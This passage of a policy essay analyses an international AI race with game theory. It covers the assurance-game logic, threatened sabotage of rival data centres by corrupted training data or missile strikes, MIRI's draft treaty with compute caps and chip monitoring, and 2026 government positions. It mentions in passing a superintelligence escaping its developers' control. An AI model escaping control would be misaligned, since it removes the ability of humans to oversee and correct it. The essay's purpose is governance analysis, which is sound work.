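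With these values, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when *q* passes *V*/*K*, or 10%. Expert estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The survey asked about AI in general, not one state racing alone. Still, two governments with the same interests could reach opposite conclusions because they trust different scientists. If one puts *q* at 5%, it will race, and a rival that puts *q* at 20% will then race as well.

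A state should hold back alone only if its entry into the race would add more than *L*/*K*, here 20 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. A superpower's entry could add that much, but a middle power's would add very little. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a weak reason for a middle power to decline AI by itself, but a strong reason for it to want the superpowers to stop.

### Why racing may defeat its purpose

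Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the superpowers are in the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They are answering people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and who assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that these make racing extremely dangerous.

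A race to build advanced AI could lead to war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the other side's project before it succeeds. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not attack if it didn't know how far the project had got, but work on that scale is hard to hide. It also might not attack if it expected to win the race itself, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

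Racing also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI. To get far enough ahead of every other army and AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop new ways of controlling it. If its developers did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies, so an American victory might end American democracy, which it was meant to defend.

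Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint is so much better than racing that even far from perfect inspections could be enough. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that races alone, which contradicts their text and appears to be a mistake. If those two numbers are swapped, a state should cooperate when it thinks there is a greater than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

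That low threshold depends on a state losing only 1 point more by being left behind than by mutual racing. But if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, the same assumption that makes racing so dangerous, being left behind is a disaster, and so is trusting a rival who turns out to be racing. If *L* rises from 20 to 100 in the higher-risk game, so that falling behind is as bad as the catastrophe itself, a state must be 90% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 50%.

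In another of their examples, the United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one. For it to hold back, inspections would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

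Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, which would let states prove their restraint without revealing military secrets. That expectation is less convincing now that the leading companies sell their models to ordinary customers and use similar models to speed up their own research.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have little faith in voluntary restraint. They argue that armies want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rely instead on the threat that rivals will disable any state's project to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, and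 believe it already describes the superpowers' position.

A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. To limit such a conflict, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

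The threat could change the lower-risk game, in which racing is always the better choice. Suppose that when one state races alone, its rival has a probability *s* of wrecking the project, which would leave the racer with a payoff of −10. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 5(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, which is negative once *s* is above one-third. Even a fairly unreliable threat could therefore make mutual restraint stable without either side having to trust the other's promises.

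It is much less certain that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to happen before the dangerous AI existed, based on a forecast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. But METR needed access to unreleased models and internal data to measure the acceleration at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service might get such information too late.

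Deterrence of this kind would protect a middle power only as a by-product. Few middle powers could themselves stop an American or Chinese project. A middle power that hosts a superpower's data centres, as the United Arab Emirates plans to, could even become a target.

### A race that may not have begun

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* covers the three dangers of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI, but it also questions whether the superpowers are racing at all. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for survival. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies associated with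 the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. If both governments came to believe the story, it could come true, because each would become less confident that the other was holding back, and in the assurance game that is enough to start a race.

The paper recommends joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if a treaty fails. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, for similar reasons, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon.

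Making racing safer also makes it more tempting. Suppose two states are holding back in the higher-risk game, and joint research then reduces the risks to those of the lower-risk game. Each state now does better by racing, so both race and their payoffs fall from 0 to −15 each. If they had already been racing, the same research would have raised their payoffs from −30 to −15 each. Safety research therefore helps states that are already racing, but it could harm states that are holding back out of fear, unless they also have an enforceable agreement.

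The evidence about China has a limit too. A secret Chinese programme would leave much the same public record as no programme.

### What an agreement would need

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It would last until researchers had learned how to control superintelligence, possibly for decades.

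The agreement needs a limit that inspectors can check, so the draft caps the number of operations used to train a model. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It is also below the roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Apertus, so Switzerland could not train another model on that scale.

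Counting operations is practical because large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and would have to find those already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40% of full speed they perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. They would pass the lower limit in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one. A single hidden cluster would therefore pose little danger, though many working together could pose more.

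Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely are immature. This would be a large concession for any government, especially if the data centre also served its army.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer be subject to monitoring. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

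The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep in touch with through interviews and whistleblower programmes. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm at home, while a chip factory is visible from space.

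The draft dates from November 2025 and is meant to take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR found that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, which suggests that little time is left for an agreement that covers only training.

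Members would also need a reason to stay. States that violated the agreement or stayed outside it would face penalties, starting with export controls and sanctions. Members would receive benefits, including access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the principle in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that every member should be able to enjoy the peaceful benefits of the technology.

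This partly solves the problem that makes AI much harder to decline than nuclear weapons, which is its value to the civilian economy. Under MIRI's draft, hospitals and factories could keep using today's models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but members would give up future general-purpose models. They would lose more than Sweden did when it gave up the bomb and kept its reactors, but much less than a country that refused AI on its own.

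MIRI argues that an agreement to hold back advanced AI could work without every state joining, provided that its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. That is plausible for restricting the training of new frontier models, but the agreement would do little about open-weight models that people outside the member states have already copied.

### A ban begun by middle powers

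Neither superpower has offered to lead such an agreement. Two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have therefore proposed that middle powers begin without them. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, members would respond with sanctions, then broader embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case they could claim a right of self-defence, as if they faced an imminent armed attack. Members would agree on these steps in advance and take them together, so that the target couldn't easily single out one member for retaliation.

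The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world output but have about 9% of the population. They would need India to join, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. India already resists a categorical ban on autonomous weapons, which would require it to give up much less than this agreement would.

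Such a coalition would have some leverage, because neither superpower can easily replace Dutch chipmaking machines and the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips. Forethought's plan would use the same leverage to get access to AI rather than to stop its development.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says the proposal openly sets out what a ban would require, and thinks those requirements show why it can't work. A member that changed its mind would have no way out, and one that broke with the others could expect large rewards. The United States could deal with the members one by one, offering Japan chips and protection while threatening South Korea with tariffs. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

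A coalition could be fragile even if every member wanted the ban. Suppose there are ten members, American retaliation does 8 units of harm to each, and a successful ban brings each 10 units of benefit. Each gains 2 units if the ban holds. But suppose one departure would break it, and each member thinks every other is 95% likely to stay. The chance that all nine others stay is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the expected benefit of staying is only 6.3 units, less than the 8 units of harm. If the ban could survive a departure, each member would be tempted to leave and let the others bear the retaliation. Heavy penalties for leaving would help, but they would also make governments less willing to join.

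Leicht is nearly as doubtful about milder methods. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and Leicht expects developers to ask the American government for help whenever a rule becomes a serious burden. The UN has no power to make a major state comply. Open attempts from abroad to constrain American companies may also discredit AI safety in the United States by making it look like a foreign cause.

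As an alternative, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, which is close to the opposite of declining it. Leicht also wants them to invest in defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, which they can do without anyone else's consent.

Schwab and colleagues see a larger role for middle powers. They agree that these states cannot individually write treaties that bind frontier developers, but think they can build the systems that support such treaties, such as model testing and incident reporting. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied currently has the power to act on its findings. They also cite Chatham House's argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

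Leicht's case is strongest against trying to force an unwilling superpower to stop. If one superpower wanted restraint, middle powers could help it by withholding chips and machines from the other, with much less fear of retaliation. They may therefore be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for starting one.

### When enforcement becomes coercion

An AI ban could force a state that wants the technology to go without it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, MIRI's draft would allow states to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

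A state that signs the agreement and then secretly breaks it has little ground for complaint, because it accepted the rules and could have used the procedure for withdrawal. But if a state never signed and others threaten it until it changes its laws, that change fails the test of freedom from coercion, however good their reasons.

Defenders of enforcement can reply that racing also affects other states. In the game, a lone racer exposes the other state to a loss of *qK* without its consent. This is a serious argument for stopping a project that really could cause a global catastrophe, but a poor one for punishing a country that wants better software for its hospitals. However, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low. Under such a limit, Brazil could face sanctions for training a Portuguese-language model that would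 have harmed nobody.

Who decides also matters. The United States and China would be the first members of the draft's governing council, which could later admit others. They would start with the best models and most of the chips, so a ban on further progress would preserve their lead. Other states could object to this, much as West Germany objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The arrangement would look less unequal if inspectors checked American and Chinese data centres as strictly as any others and an independent body ruled on violations. Refusing to sell chips to a holdout is also a much milder way to pressure its government than attacking its data centres.

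Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement, because no rational state would want superintelligence if it trusted the others not to build it. That holds only for governments that consider the danger large. A government that puts the risk at 1% would probably see the agreement's sanctions as an attempt by the leading powers to protect their position.

Deterrence by sabotage involves even less consent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. The rival would not need the agreement of a court or council, and it might act only because it fears falling behind.

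### Where governments and developers stood in late 2026

Some of the most prominent calls for restraint in 2026 came from the companies building advanced AI. In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, followed on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace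 the frontier of automated AI development". TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasizes that they wanted to prepare ways of coordinating later and were not asking for a slowdown now. Such tools could matter a good deal in an assurance game, because each side needs evidence that the other is holding back.

AI companies face the same problem as states. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause model training, and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". But a company that pauses for long risks losing customers and staff to competitors that keep training.

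In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months in early 2026, so the United States could probably wait once without losing its lead. Several waits in a row could use up the lead unless China slowed down too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

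David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and one of the main opponents, criticized a draft bill in October. The bill, written by Anthropic, treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed limit, because each year more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations. But models below the limit also become more capable as algorithms improve, so the same limit can become both too strict for small companies and too loose for safety. Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

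Trump has mostly treated AI as a contest with China. In May he postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models because he did not want to endanger the American lead, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He signed a weaker version in June. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Early in November he said that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the game's terms, he seems to consider the prize large and the danger small, and a government with those beliefs would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Ferguson, a historian, wants the superpowers to negotiate AI arms control as they did nuclear arms control after the Cuban missile crisis,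 but in June he saw little sign of an agreement.

China's stated position is more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and supports a role for the United Nations. It also holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to stop developing more capable models. China could also cite its defence of equal rights to reject any limit that preserved an American lead. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did agree on one narrow point, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

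Britain is attempting something between a ban and national rules. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could give each of them better information about the other's AI. But the announced subjects do not include a limit on training, and without one, neither country could tell from that information whether the other was holding back.
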